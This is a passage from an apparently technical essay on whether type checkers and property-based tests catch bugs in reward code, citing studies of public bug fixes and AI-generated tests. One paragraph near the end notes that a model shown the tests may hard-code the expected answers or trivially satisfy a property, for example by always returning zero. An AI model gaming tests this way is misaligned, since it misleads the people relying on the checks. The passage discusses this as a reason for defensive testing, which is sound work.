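Gao et al. and Khan et al. both studied bugs that had reached public repositories, because mistakes that programmers fix within minutes, such as passing two arguments in the wrong order, leave no record. Public bugs have usually survived testing and review, which remove many of the errors that a type checker would have caught. Both teams therefore consider their figures a lower bound, and Gao et al. think theirs probably understates the benefit greatly.

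This argument seems weaker for reward code. Many of the private bugs that a type checker catches would have crashed the program soon anyway, and a crash on the first step of training does little harm. The dangerous reward bugs run without raising an error, like the public bugs in these studies.

The study is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers knew from the fix where each bug was and added annotations there. A project gets the same protection only if its programmers have already annotated that part of the code and deal with every error the checker reports.

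Oh and Oh (2024) collected 68 real type errors from 20 open-source projects for *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*. Existing tools together caught only 16, even though all 68 were the kind of error such tools look for. Oh and Oh's own tool, Pyinder, caught 34, but they had designed it after studying the same 68 errors, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others. The test predates the stable releases of ty and Pyrefly.

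Running a type checker doesn't guarantee that it checks everything. In *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, Nsofor and Greenman (2025) examined 221 GitHub projects that use mypy and identified eight patterns in how programmers use `Any`. They say `Any` greatly weakens the type system but makes it easier to adopt.

### What property-based tests find

Property-based testing has no equivalent of the 15% figure. Researchers can add annotations to old code by a fixed procedure, but to add a property they have to decide what the code should do, which is hard to do fairly after reading the fix. Most of the evidence therefore comes from deliberately planted bugs.

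Ravi and Coblenz found that property-based tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection includes an item were over 19 times as effective at finding planted faults as other kinds. Such tests would miss a flipped sign in reward code, and the monotonicity tests that catch it are among the less effective kinds. However, that ranking is an average over many kinds of program, so it is weak evidence of how well a monotonicity test works on a formula with two terms.

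de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, looked at what programmers choose to test, sorting 367 property-based tests from 244 projects into nine categories. Such a count shows what is popular, which isn't necessarily what finds bugs.

The largest experiment on real bugs is in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, where an AI agent went through 933 modules and produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports and judged 56% of them valid. They considered 16 of the 50 worth reporting to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Validity was also hard to judge, as the reviewers' agreement before discussion was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

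Reports cost $5.56 each on average, or about $10 per valid bug by the researchers' estimate. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the 50 reports came from the top 80% as ranked by an AI grader. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were valid.

One of the bugs resembled a reward bug. NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned a negative number, which the distribution never produces. The function subtracted two nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors made up most of the result. Nothing crashed, and the result had the right type. The agent found the bug by testing the rule that no sample is negative, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

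Another report shows how hard it can be to tell what code is meant to do. The agent found that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars, though they agreed that it was confusing. Reward code is likely to raise this problem more often. The delivery robot's ten lines have no comments, let alone the documentation and many users that a date library has. If an agent reads only those lines, its only evidence that collisions should reduce the reward is the name `penalty`.

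### When a model writes the code

AI systems now write much of the code that trains other AI systems, including reward code, so it matters whether the checks work on machine-written programs. A type checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the program. The main differences are who writes the types and tests, and what information they use to write them.

Early attempts to have language models write property-based tests went badly. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* cites a 2023 study in which Vikram and colleagues tested this on 40 functions from Python libraries. With the best model and prompt, only 41% of the generated tests ran without error and passed on the existing code, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. The newer paper's agent did better partly because it could run its tests, examine the failures and revise. It used a model from August 2025, so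 its results probably understate what agents can do now.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* also describes a 2025 system by He and colleagues in which one model writes a program and another writes property-based tests from the problem description. If a test fails, the first model gets the failure and tries again. This produced better programs than the same process with example-based tests. Working from the description should also help the second model avoid copying the first one's mistakes, which a test that repeats the program's formula would do.

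Generated inputs also help when a model can see the tests, because a model told to make a test pass may write code that returns the expected answers for the listed examples. *Hypothesis-awkward* points out that nobody can fit a program to inputs that don't exist until the test runs. However, a model can still write code that satisfies the property without being correct, for example by always returning zero, so an ordinary test with a known answer is worth keeping here too.

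Types can also constrain the model while it writes code. In type-constrained generation, which Mündler and colleagues proposed in 2025, a program rules out any next token that can't be part of well-typed code, which prevents type errors instead of reporting them. The benefit for reward code depends on which types the code uses. The constraint would block `rating + penalty` if the two values had separate `Reward` and `Penalty` classes, but not if they were plain numbers. Even with the classes, the model could still add the two numbers through `.value`.

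### Applying the figures to ten lines of arithmetic

The studies closest to reward code don't report what share of bugs the checks catch. Ore and colleagues found unit inconsistencies in 11% of the robot programs they checked, but those programs weren't reward functions. Mallozzi and colleagues verified a single driving reward but didn't count the mistakes they fixed.

The 15% figure is probably too high for plain annotations on a reward formula, which would have caught none of the six Gymnasium defects. But six defects are too few to show that reward code differs from other code. If checkers caught 15% of such defects, they would still miss all six 38% of the time (0.85⁶).

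The 15% figure could just as easily be too low for nominal types and unit types. Gao and colleagues call the two type systems they tested relatively weak and expect stronger ones to do better. Neither they nor Khan and colleagues redesigned a program to give its quantities separate types, which would let the type checker catch a swapped reward and penalty.

The findings about effort apply to reward code more reliably than the catch rates do. Khan and colleagues needed an average of six annotations and 16 minutes to catch a type-related bug, mostly in large projects that they didn't know. An engineer who has just written a ten-line reward function knows what every value means and would need less time. Annotating takes more work if the values come from a library that returns `Any`.

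Gao and colleagues' method would work for reward code. Researchers would collect fixes to reward functions, restore the faulty versions and try each check on them. Finding enough bugs would be the hard part. Thomas and colleagues found 41 cases in 2,787 posts, and at that rate a sample of 400 would take about 27,000 posts. A search that also kept generic coding errors would find more bugs per post, including any flipped signs.
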